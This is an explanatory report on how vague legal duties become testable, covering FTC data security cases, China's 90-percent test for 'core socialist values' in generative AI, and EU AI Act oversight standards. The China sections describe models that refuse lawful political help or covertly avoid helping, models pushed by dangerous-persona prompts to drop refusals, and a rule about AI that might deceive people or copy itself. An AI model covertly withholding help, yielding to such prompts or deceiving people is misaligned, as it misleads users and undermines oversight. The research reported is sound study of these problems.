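The FTC could in theory have written a general rule on data security, but the procedure for such rules is so burdensome that by 2010 the agency had not used it for 32 years, and it pursued companies one at a time instead. In 2002 it accused Microsoft of overstating the security of an online service, and from 2005 it also treated poor security as unfair in itself.

In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, Solove and Hartzog (2014) reviewed 154 privacy and security complaints and found that all but six had a settlement. A company that settled usually paid nothing and admitted nothing, but it often had to run a security programme and submit to outside assessments for twenty years. Each violation of the settlement could cost it up to $16,000.

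Solove and Hartzog argued that the settlements had become the functional equivalent of common law, which judges build up case by case. The FTC published its complaints and orders, stayed consistent with earlier ones and expected similar companies to take note. Privacy lawyers studied them almost word by word to advise their clients. Each case made the meaning of "unfair" more specific. Solove and Hartzog compiled a long list of practices the FTC had objected to, including storing data unencrypted, keeping data longer than needed, allowing common passwords and throwing records into unsecured dumpsters.

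Critics replied that a settlement is only a contract with one company, which may have signed it to avoid publicity. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, doubted that the FTC's more than fifty data security settlements amounted to common law. It also thought the FTC's procedure would produce different law from ordinary litigation. Others objected that the Constitution bars the government from punishing people under a law that gives them no fair notice of what it forbids, and that the FTC had never set out what companies had to do.

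The list of bad practices only partly answers that objection, because the FTC usually alleged that several failures, "taken together", were unreasonable. A company that had fixed half of them could not tell whether it had done enough.

### Three breaches at Wyndham

Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's network three times in 2008 and 2009. The first time, they guessed login details until they got into an administrator's account. The second time, Wyndham took two months to notice, and then found malware from the first attack on the systems of more than thirty hotels. It learned of the third attack from a credit card company.

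The FTC alleged that the hackers obtained the card details of more than 619,000 customers, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraud. It also alleged that hotels stored card details in readable text, and that the user name and password for one hotel's system, made by Micros, were both "micros".

Wyndham asked the courts to dismiss the unfairness claim because the FTC had not given fair notice of the specific security practices it required. It argued that it was entitled to know the agency's interpretation with "ascertainable certainty". Courts had applied that strict standard when they deferred to an agency's reading of a law, since an agency could choose any reasonable reading and might change it under a new president. But Wyndham had also argued seven times that there was no FTC interpretation for the courts to defer to. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, proceeded on that basis.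 If judges were to interpret the statute themselves, Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute meant. A civil law on business fails to give that notice only if its standard is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all".

The judges thought the 1994 test was precise enough because it requires companies to compare the harm that better security would prevent with its cost to consumers. Suppose a firewall costs a hotel chain $200,000 a year, which it passes on to guests, and cuts the annual chance of a breach from 20 to 5 percent. If a breach would cost guests $10 million, the firewall saves them an expected $1.5 million a year, so going without it is clearly unreasonable.

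The chain then considers a monitoring system that costs $300,000 a year. One expert thinks it would cut the chance of a breach from 5 to 1 percent, saving guests an expected $400,000. Another thinks it would cut the chance only to 3 percent, saving them an expected $200,000. The system is worth buying only if the first expert is right.

The Third Circuit accepted that some cases would be borderline but held that companies have no right to a law without such cases. Wyndham's case wasn't borderline. The FTC alleged that the company used no firewalls at all at critical points in its network. In the judges' view, Wyndham had little excuse for not realising, once hackers had broken in twice, that it might lose in court. The FTC had also published a guide in 2007 that advised against many of the practices in question, and all five groups of allegations in a 2006 complaint against a company called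 CardSystems closely resembled those against Wyndham.

This partly supports Solove and Hartzog, since the judges treated earlier complaints as a source of notice. But they found the settlement orders "of little use" for understanding the law, and conceded that it might be unfair to expect a company in 2008 to have read the complaints or the orders. They let the case continue without ruling on whether Wyndham had broken the law.

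### The LabMD file

Companies ultimately agreed to all but one of the FTC's data security orders after 2002, according to Milch and Bieler's *A New Decade and New Cybersecurity Orders at the FTC* (2020). The exception was LabMD, a laboratory that tested samples for cancer.

Around 2005, someone installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the computer of LabMD's billing manager, against company policy. The manager used it to share a folder. From July 2007 to May 2008, that folder contained a 1,718-page file on 9,300 people, including their social security numbers and codes for their laboratory tests. Between two and five million people were on the file-sharing network at any time. Tiversa, a data security company, downloaded the file and offered to sell LabMD its help, falsely claiming that the file had spread and that other people were searching for it. LabMD refused, and in 2009 Tiversa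 arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

The FTC issued a complaint against LabMD in 2013. An administrative judge dismissed it because the agency had not proved that consumers had suffered substantial injury or were likely to. In 2016 the commissioners reversed that decision and ordered LabMD, which had stopped operating by then, to maintain a "comprehensive information security program" that was "reasonably designed" to protect personal data.

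LabMD appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court. In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), Judge Tjoflat assumed for the sake of argument that the company's security had been unfair. The court threw out the order anyway because it was too vague to enforce. According to Orrick's *The Devil Is in the Details* (2018), the two sides had devoted only six pages of their briefs to that point.

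Tjoflat imagined what would happen if the FTC tried to enforce such an order. The agency tells a judge that LabMD's programme lacks some measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC disagrees. The order doesn't mention x, so the judge has no basis for choosing between them. The FTC therefore can't prove a violation by the "clear and convincing" evidence required.

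If the judge ordered LabMD to add x anyway, the judge would be rewriting the order at a hearing meant only to enforce it. The FTC could then return to demand y and later z, until the court was in effect managing the company. A company that guessed wrong about what the order required could face penalties of up to $41,484 per violation or per day.

The opinion goes a little too far in calling all five required parts of the programme "equally vague". One of them required a named employee to be accountable for security, which an inspector could easily check. But the criticism of the main clause is fair. Tjoflat also suggested an order that LabMD would have known how to follow, telling it to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. That order would not have covered the outdated operating systems and poor staff training that the FTC had also alleged.

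### Breaching a duty and obeying an order

The two judgments are compatible, although both concerned "reasonable" security. A court deciding whether a company has breached a duty looks back at what the company did. If the company had no firewall at all, the court doesn't have to determine how good a firewall must be. But an order applies to the future, and the company has to know what will be enough to avoid a penalty. If the hotel chain were ordered to have "reasonable" security, it would not know whether it had to buy the monitoring system.

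A duty can therefore be clear enough for a court to find a breach but too vague to copy into an order. CK had a similar problem in Austria, where the first court found that Dun & Bradstreet had breached its duty but did not specify what she should receive. California's suit against OpenAI also asks a court to order a company to change its practices.

An obvious objection to Tjoflat's reasoning is that courts regularly decide negligence cases in which experts disagree about reasonable care. The better argument for demanding more precision in an order is that violating one could cost a company tens of thousands of dollars a day, while its first "unfair" practice usually cost it nothing.

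### More specific orders

In January 2020 the FTC (2020) announced that it had improved its data security orders. The law firm Alston & Bird (2020) found the changes in seven orders from the previous year. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Announces Improvements to FTC Orders in Data Security Cases* (2020), the FTC now required specific safeguards matching the failures alleged in each complaint, partly to answer criticism that its orders were too vague.

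Companies still had to hire outside assessors, but the assessors now had to identify the evidence for their conclusions, such as interviews and samples they had taken themselves. The FTC could see the assessors' working papers and would decide every two years whether to reapprove the assessors. Companies also had to present their security programme to the board, and senior executives had to certify compliance every year.

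The order against LabMD and the 2019 order against Equifax, a credit agency whose data breach had affected about 147 million people, show the difference in wording:

| | LabMD, 2016 | Equifax, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | "reasonable safeguards to control the risks identified through risk assessment" | "training for software developers relating to secure software development principles" |
| What an inspector can check | Whether the company assessed its risks and adopted some safeguards | Whether developers received the training and what it covered |
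| What remains open | Which safeguards are enough | How thorough the training must be |

Milch and Bieler noticed that the 2019 orders had almost dropped the word "reasonable" from their security requirements and instead listed what companies had to do "at a minimum". They doubted that this would satisfy the Eleventh Circuit, since a company still couldn't know what else it might have to do, and experts would still argue about that. This is a good point about the unlisted measures, but the FTC can now enforce the listed ones without arguing over what is reasonable. For example, Equifax would clearly be in breach if it trained no developers.

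The FTC went further for financial companies under its jurisdiction, such as mortgage lenders, because a separate statute instructs it to set security standards for them. Its original Safeguards Rule of 2002 mostly told them to assess their risks and design suitable safeguards. With the FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021), the agency amended the rule to give companies more guidance on matters such as encryption and access controls. As eCFR's *Elements*, the official online text, showed in August 2026, a company must now, among other things:

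- encrypt customer information, both in storage and when sending it over outside networks;
- require more than a password to log in to its systems;
- test its defences with a simulated attack every year and scan for known weaknesses every six months, unless it monitors its systems continuously;
- report in writing to its board at least once a year;
- notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering a breach that involves at least 500 consumers.

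An inspector can check most of these without deciding what "reasonable" means. But the person in charge of the company's security can approve substitutes for the first two, so the company decides part of what the rule requires. A company could also meet every item on the list and still break the rule, because the amended text in the FTC's *Standards for safeguarding customer information* (2022) requires the programme as a whole to be "reasonably designed".

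### The end of deference

Under the 1984 *Chevron* decision, American courts had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. *Stay Inside the Lines*, an article on the ruling's effects, explains that an agency such as the FTC must now persuade judges that its reading is the best one. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, judges may still give weight to an agency's expertise, and interpretations that courts upheld under *Chevron* remain in effect.

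The FTC had less *Chevron* deference to lose than most agencies. American Action Forum's *Loper Bright and the FTC* cites research which found that courts applied *Chevron* in only 36.4 percent of cases about the FTC's readings of statutes, compared with 81.3 percent for the agency that regulates railways. The *Wyndham* court did not defer to the FTC. The Supreme Court also recognised that a statute can give an agency discretion, in which case judges mainly have to enforce the limits of that discretion. Public Citizen's *How Much Deference Must Courts Give Federal Consumer Protection Agency Determinations* points out that Congress chose the word "unfair" for its flexibility, which supports reading the FTC Act as giving the agency discretion. The Safeguards Rule has firmer support, because Congress expressly told the FTC to write security standards for financial companies.

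*Loper Bright* may also weaken the fair notice defence. The Third Circuit linked "ascertainable certainty" to deference, and judges no longer defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. By that logic, a company contesting the FTC's reading of "unfair" can now ask a court to interpret the word independently, but it has a weaker claim that the agency should have told it the precise meaning in advance.

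A general data security rule would give companies more certainty. The FTC was still working on one in 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024). But the law firm Debevoise expected the agency's new leadership to avoid novel rules, seek fewer civil penalties and choose its unfairness cases more selectively, while keeping data security a priority (*Federal Trade Commission Bureau of Consumer Protection Under the Second Trump Administration*, 2025). Without such a rule, companies outside finance and other specially regulated fields still have to infer much of what the FTC considers reasonable from its complaints and settlements.

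## China's numerical test for political values in generative AI

China requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", a duty even vaguer than "reasonable" data security. A committee later set a pass mark of 90 percent for meeting it. No other law comes as close to setting a numerical test for an AI model's values.

The duty comes from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 applies to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. It prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, among other things. It also requires respect for other people's rights and measures against discrimination. An engineer can't tell from Article 4 whether a model may describe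 a failed government policy.

Seven government bodies, including the ministries for industry and the police, issued the Measures. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, runs the registration system. Inspectors can make a company explain its training data and algorithms. Penalties come mainly from older laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws don't cover a violation, the authorities can issue a warning or order corrections, and can suspend the service if the company refuses to comply or the case is serious.

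### From a phrase to a pass mark

In February 2024, less than eight months after the government issued the Measures, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), which explained how to test for compliance. State institutes, universities and companies such as Baidu and Alibaba helped to draft it. Providers were to assess their services against it and submit the results when they registered.

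A revised version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect as national standard GB/T 45654-2025 on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it as a recommended standard, as the "T" indicates. But one of its stated purposes is to support registration, so a company that wants to register has a strong reason to follow it.

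The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern core socialist values and largely repeat Article 4, nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights. The last two risks are inaccurate answers and useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

The company then writes at least 2,000 test questions. It needs 50 or more for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 or more for each of the others. The questions must cover every language the service supports, and the company should update them at least once a month. It must also write down how to decide whether an answer contains one of the risks. It then runs these tests:

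| What the company tests | Size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 checked by software | At least 90% contain none of the risks, in both checks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
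| Training data, checked by people | – | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

A model could pass the first test by refusing to answer anything, because a refusal contains none of the risks. The third test prevents this with questions on China's political system, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health. The model has to talk about the political system without saying anything on the list. The 90 percent requirement applies to the model's output before any further processing, so the company can't pass just by filtering out bad answers.

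The company also has to check each source of training data, such as a website, before collecting from it. If more than 5 percent of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not use that source. It must repeat the check after collecting the data and then filter all the remaining data.

### A model that passes with 80 failures

Suppose a company has a bank of 2,000 questions and its staff check the model's answers to 1,000 of them, picked at random. They find a listed risk in 80 answers. The model scores 92 percent and passes this check, which allows up to 100 such answers.

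Based on this result, the company should expect between 55 and 105 failures if it also asked the other 1,000 questions in the bank. The result is a much weaker guide to how the model will answer users' questions, because the company wrote the test questions itself and did not sample them from real conversations. A sample of this size also can't rule out rare failures. The standard suggests using a bank of test questions to improve the model, but it doesn't require the company to keep those questions out of the assessment. A model could therefore do better on the test than on other questions about the same subjects.

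The pass mark also applies to all the risks together, so a model could fail every question about separatism and still pass both this test and the refusal test. If the bank contains the minimum of 50 questions on separatism, about 25 will be in the sample, and the 80 failures could include all of them. For the refusal test, the minimum is 20 questions on separatism out of 500, or about 12 in a sample of 300, and the model may wrongly answer 15.

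The number is exact, but reviewers still have to decide what counts as a failure. Suppose that, out of 1,000 answers, 80 are clear failures and another 40 are debatable. A lenient reviewer would give the model 92 percent and a strict one 88 percent. For *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three legal experts independently judged 249 answers. Their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The standard has made "core socialist values" considerably less vague, but some vagueness remains in the reviewers' instructions, which each company writes for itself.

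### Registration and penalties

Only services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and register, and the Measures don't define that phrase. If a company offers its own model, it files with the Cyberspace Administration. If its app only calls a model that another company has already filed, it registers with the local branch. Either way, the app must display the name and number of the model it uses.

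By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the first procedure and 955 apps the second, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Cui and colleagues report that 663 services had completed the first procedure eleven months earlier. The announcement does not include the number of applicants that failed, so it is hard to tell how often the 90 percent threshold keeps a model off the market.

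Under the 2024 document, a company could test itself or hire an assessor, and the managers responsible had to sign the report. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, as reporting that specialised teams from the regulator also audited models, focusing strongly on politically sensitive questions. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of political and pornographic content.

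The penalties that news outlets have reported are mostly for more basic failures:

- In Shanghai, the same campaign had by June 2025 removed more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents that broke the rules. Its targets included unregistered services and tools that undress people in photographs, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025).
- In Chongqing, regulators penalised a platform that lacked the required moderation systems and whose chat function produced prohibited material (MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025)).
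- In April 2026, the national regulator penalised CapCut and two other apps because they had not properly labelled AI-generated content (TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026)).

None of these reports mentions a company that scored below 90 percent. The Chongqing case comes closest to enforcing the duty on content, but even there the violation included missing moderation systems.

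It isn't always clear which authority should act. Sheng, Liu and Yao (2026), in *基于行政执法责任界分的生成式人工智能内容安全监管研究*, complain that the duties of the police, the internet regulator and the industry ministry are vague and overlap. They work at a research institute of the police ministry, which also helped draft the standard. The standard's translators at Georgetown University doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter requirements, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

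### How Chinese models answer

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations with each model. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, while the five American models refused at most 3 percent of the time. The gap was much smaller for 30 less sensitive topics, so general caution or weaker technology can't fully explain the difference.

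ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one released before the Measures took effect. This suggests the Measures may have made models more restrictive, but it is only one model, and its academic origins might also explain the difference. Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals. The refusals could also come from Chinese training data, which already reflect decades of censorship.

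Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and set otherwise identical versions in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place. Four Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the requests set in China, 24.0 percent of those set abroad and 28.5 percent of those set in the invented place. Kimi, one of the Chinese models, gave detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city but not with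 the same petition in Chinese cities. American models showed the same pattern more weakly, refusing 22.9 percent of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad.

The Chinese models also refused requests for help with organising more often than requests for help with expressing an opinion, even in support of the government. They refused 53.7 percent of requests to organise pro-government activity, compared with 23.6 percent of requests to express pro-government views. Lawful petitions aren't on the list of 31 risks, though a cautious company might think one could undermine "social stability". The test for excessive refusals is unlikely to discourage such caution, because its required topics don't include petitions or other forms of organising.

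Liu and colleagues can't say whether regulation, training data or general safety training produced these refusals. They also compared political requests with other harmful ones and found no statistically clear evidence that Chinese models as a group were especially restrictive about politics. Changing the place in a request gave much stronger evidence, because everything else in the request stayed the same.

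Their results also show why the method of counting refusals matters. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23 percent of the answers to political requests avoided helping without openly refusing, for instance by pointing the user to official channels, compared with 2 percent in English. A company that counted only explicit refusals would make its model look more helpful than it is.

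Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, wrote 3,100 questions based on the 2024 list of risks and used other models to judge most of the answers. On core socialist values, DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe answers to 14.8 percent of the questions in Chinese and 59.5 percent in English. The rates for DeepSeek-V3 were 4.5 and 9.9 percent. R1 would have missed the 90 percent mark on these questions in both languages, though it might have done better if its own developer had written them. The 2025 standard partly addresses the language gap by requiring questions in every language a service supports, but it sets no minimum number for each language.

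### Values as a list of topics

China's approach has an advantage over most of the laws discussed so far, because a company knows how many questions to write, how many answers to check and what score it needs. Under the GDPR, companies waited almost nine years for the Court of Justice to interpret "meaningful information about the logic involved". The standard also avoids the question of whose values a model should follow, because the state has already decided. A legislature that wanted to leave room for disagreement about values would find it harder to write the list.

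A duty about values can be tested once someone has turned the values into prohibited content, but a model can pass the test without holding those values. Cui and colleagues put 2,303 questions in Chinese to 20 models and judged the answers by the 2024 document. Five of the 11 non-Chinese models reached the threshold. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 scored 98.3 percent, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 98.0 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 95.7 percent. Presumably neither American company trained its model to uphold core socialist values. Their models can pass because American developers also try to prevent much of the prohibited content, such as promoting terrorism or invading people's privacy.

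The test did pick up some political differences. Chinese models scored higher on average in every category, with the widest gaps on core socialist values and China's constitution. They also held up better when the researchers told models to adopt a dangerous persona and not to refuse. Their average score fell from 97 to 91 percent, while the non-Chinese models' average fell from 89 to 61 percent. But in preliminary results from a different set of requests, Liu and colleagues used software to search for other wordings and got Chinese models to comply with 74.5 percent of the requests the models had first refused in English.

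All these tests check a model's answers to questions about listed topics. The 2024 document also told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. These behaviors are much closer to what researchers mean by misalignment, but the document set no test or pass mark for them, and the requirements in the 2025 standard don't mention them.

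## Interpretability duties in the EU AI Act and the technical standards behind them

The European Commission requested technical standards for AI in May 2023, and the first one took legal effect under the AI Act in October 2026. It covers how companies should organise quality management. The standards on how people should understand and oversee an AI system are still drafts. By comparison, China's standards committee took less than eight months to turn "core socialist values" into a numerical test.

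### Systems and models

The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research note updated in October 2026. A system is the tool that somebody puts to use. A general-purpose model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, can do many kinds of work, and its developer has separate duties. If a software firm builds a tool for sorting job applications on top of a GPT model, the firm is the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer that uses the tool is the deployer. A provider outside the EU has the same duties if it sells its system there, under Article 2 as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

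A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because Annex III of the Act lists its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives exam scoring, recruitment and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. Annex III would cover the scores in the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet cases if an AI system calculates them. According to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, Annex III exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

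### What the provider has to build

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state, among other things, the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. An inspector can easily check whether the instructions include these items. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A provider whose system has no such ability could argue it has nothing to describe. The provider might still breach the general duty, but someone would first have to decide how much transparency is sufficient.

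A bank's manual might state that 12 of every 100 borrowers with a score of 46 failed to repay, and that the system is less accurate for people with short credit histories. The bank could then interpret a score of 46 quite well without knowing why a particular applicant received it.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. As VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) explains, the provider either builds the oversight measures into the system or leaves some for the deployer to implement. The person in charge must be able to:

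- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- interpret its output correctly;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This requirement is close to a rule in Kaplow's sense, while "effectively" is a standard. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, much as data protection regulators had demanded of human reviewers in 2018. A provider whose system falls short of Article 13 or 14 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

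### Article 86 and the GDPR compared

Articles 13 and 14 protect the applicant only indirectly, by helping the company that uses the system, while Article 86 gives her a right of her own.

| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | The controller | The deployer |
| Type of decision | "based solely on automated processing" | Taken "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system |
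| Uses covered | Any | Those in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| Effect on the person | "legal effects" or "similarly significantly affects" | Nearly the same words, but she must also consider the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| What she receives | "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the significance and envisaged consequences | "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken" |
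| Relation to other EU law | Applies in its own right | Applies only where EU law does not already provide the right |

The main addition is in the second row. In Amsterdam, a driver lost the right to an explanation because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, which meant the decision was no longer solely automated. That interview would probably not matter under Article 86, as long as Uber had based its decision on the output of a listed system. A company that adds an employee at the end of the process to avoid explaining a decision under the GDPR may therefore have to explain it under the AI Act. The AI Act also has the word "explanations" in its binding text, while the GDPR has it only in its preamble.

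In other respects the new right is narrower. The people who wrote to their home insurers would gain nothing from it, because Annex III covers insurance pricing only for life and health policies. But the condition about harm should be easier to meet, since it depends on what the person herself considers harmful.

Article 86 is less clear about how much an explanation must contain. A bank could tell a rejected applicant that its loan officer considered her employment history and an AI-generated score, and refused her mainly because the score was low. This describes the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't explain why her score was low. Under the GDPR, the Court of Justice requires an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", and a court could read "meaningful" in Article 86 as requiring just as much. But a bank would probably argue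 that Article 86 requires less, because "role" is a weaker word than the GDPR's "logic".

The bank may also have bought the system and know little about how it works. Article 13 should help, because it requires the provider to give the bank enough information to interpret the score. Deployers must also tell people when they use a listed system to make or help make a decision about them, so an applicant should at least know to ask about it. If she gets no answer, she can complain to a national authority. But the Act sets no specific fine for breaching Article 86, so any penalty depends on national law.

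### Doubts among the authors of the principles

The demand for explainability in EU policy goes back to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission appointed in 2018 to write ethical guidelines. Schmude and colleagues interviewed 14 experts, including former members of the group. They recruited the experts from European universities and public institutions, and chose them partly for their work in EU institutions, legislatures or standards bodies. Each expert sorted 40 cards naming ways to explain or contest a decision. The experts also discussed an algorithm that the French welfare agency uses to detect fraud, first from the perspective of a person it had flagged and then from the agency's.

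One former member of the group remembered that its lawyers, human rights experts and practitioners had all agreed that explainability was a fundamental requirement. Another recalled, "We put as principle something that wasn't really possible 100%." The group kept the principle anyway, partly because people need explanations to contest decisions. In its guidelines, it asked for explanations "to the extent possible" and, where a model was too opaque, for other safeguards such as records of how a decision came about.

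These are two anonymous people's memories of a committee that finished its guidelines in 2019, and the study doesn't show how many of their colleagues shared their doubts. Still, the two had little reason to invent a weakness in their own work. If they remember correctly, the vagueness was at least partly deliberate, and the experts left others to work out what was possible.

The experts interviewed also disagreed about what an explanation is for. Some meant an account of how the system works, while others meant the reasons that justify using it and the names of the people responsible. An accurate account of how a fraud-detection algorithm works doesn't show that the agency using it was right to flag someone. Experts worried that institutions would be "submerged by requests" if they explained their decisions properly.

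### From request to presumption

The Act leaves most of the technical work to harmonised standards. EU product law has worked this way since 1985. Legislators write "essential requirements", such as a requirement that toys be safe, and engineers work out the details. The European Commission described how this works for AI in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

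The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write the standards. Experts appointed by national standards bodies draft them in the organisations' joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The national bodies publish the drafts for comment and vote on them. The Commission checks each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a provider which follows the standard complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

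Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that does not follow them must show in some other way that its system is, for example, "sufficiently transparent". Providers of biometric systems have a further incentive to follow the standards, because they can then assess their own systems instead of needing an outside body to do it.

Under the Commission's criteria for accepting a standard, the standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. It should also avoid interpreting the legal requirements, but engineers can hardly specify sufficient transparency without deciding what "sufficient" means. Its requirements should concern the product, not the competence of the company. This criterion fits human oversight poorly, because oversight depends heavily on the person doing it.

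About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission also refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, as a substitute for the quality management standard, because its definition of risk differs from the AI Act's. The Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, while international management standards generally define it as the effect of uncertainty, which can include a threat to the company's own goals.

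The Commission's standardisation request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act but not Article 86, so no harmonised standard will specify what explanation a rejected applicant must receive. Deployers, authorities and courts will have to work that out, as they did under the GDPR.

### What the drafts cover

The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is the more advanced of the two that matter most for interpretability. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition, shows how the committee has divided up Article 14:

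| Article 14 | Draft standard |
|---|---|
| Ignore, override or reverse the output, or stop the system | Separate functional requirements for each, including the move to a "safe state" |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Clauses on awareness and on testing for the bias |
| Interpret the output correctly | Support for interpreting outputs, and training material for the people in charge |
| Oversee the system "effectively" | Review afterwards, intervention after an alert, or continuous monitoring |
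| Two people confirm a biometric match | Technical prevention of unreviewed results, and clauses on reviewers' independence and competence |

The clause on testing for automation bias is potentially the biggest step beyond the Act, which only calls for overseers to remain aware of it. A company can meet that duty with a slide in a training course, whereas a test could show whether overseers catch the system's mistakes. The draft also covers how quickly someone has to react, and systems too fast for a human to intervene in real time.

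On interpretation, the draft concentrates on helping the person who reads the output, which fits the Act's meaning of interpretability.

The transparency standard, prEN 18229-2, should do the most to define what Article 13 requires. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as providing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. The committee had planned to cover transparency, human oversight and logging (the automatic recording of what a system does) in one document, which ISS, the Serbian standards body, listed with a comment period ending in November 2024. In February 2026, VDE still expected that document to cover human oversight. By May, the first part covered only logging, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, and the committee sent it out for comment again.

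DIN published the oversight draft on 7 August 2026, priced from €105.20, and took comments until 7 October. The committee must address the comments before the Commission can assess a final version. The only finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management. On 19 October, the Commission announced its publication in the Official Journal, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported. The European Parliament's note lists all the others as still under development in October.

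### Private committees and questions of rights

The Court of Justice has twice considered the legal status of these standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued its supplier over stone that damaged a new building, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. The Court held that the standard was part of EU law, even though a private organisation had written it, and that the Court could therefore interpret it. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly because of copyright, but the Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in letting people read standards that are part of EU law.

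Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the committee on AI and that the public cannot find out who the experts work for. The European Commission (2025) had told the group in a letter that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produce or for how they work. The Ombudsman asked how this fitted with *James Elliott*, which requires the Commission to monitor the work in detail. The Commission accepted that duty but maintained that it may not interfere with the technical content. Seven of its officials follow the committee's work but cannot vote.

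The Commission defended industry's role by saying that translating law into specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise". It also cited a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. Outsiders can't easily check this breakdown, because even the committee's list of members omits their employers, and an "independent" might be a consultant with industrial clients.

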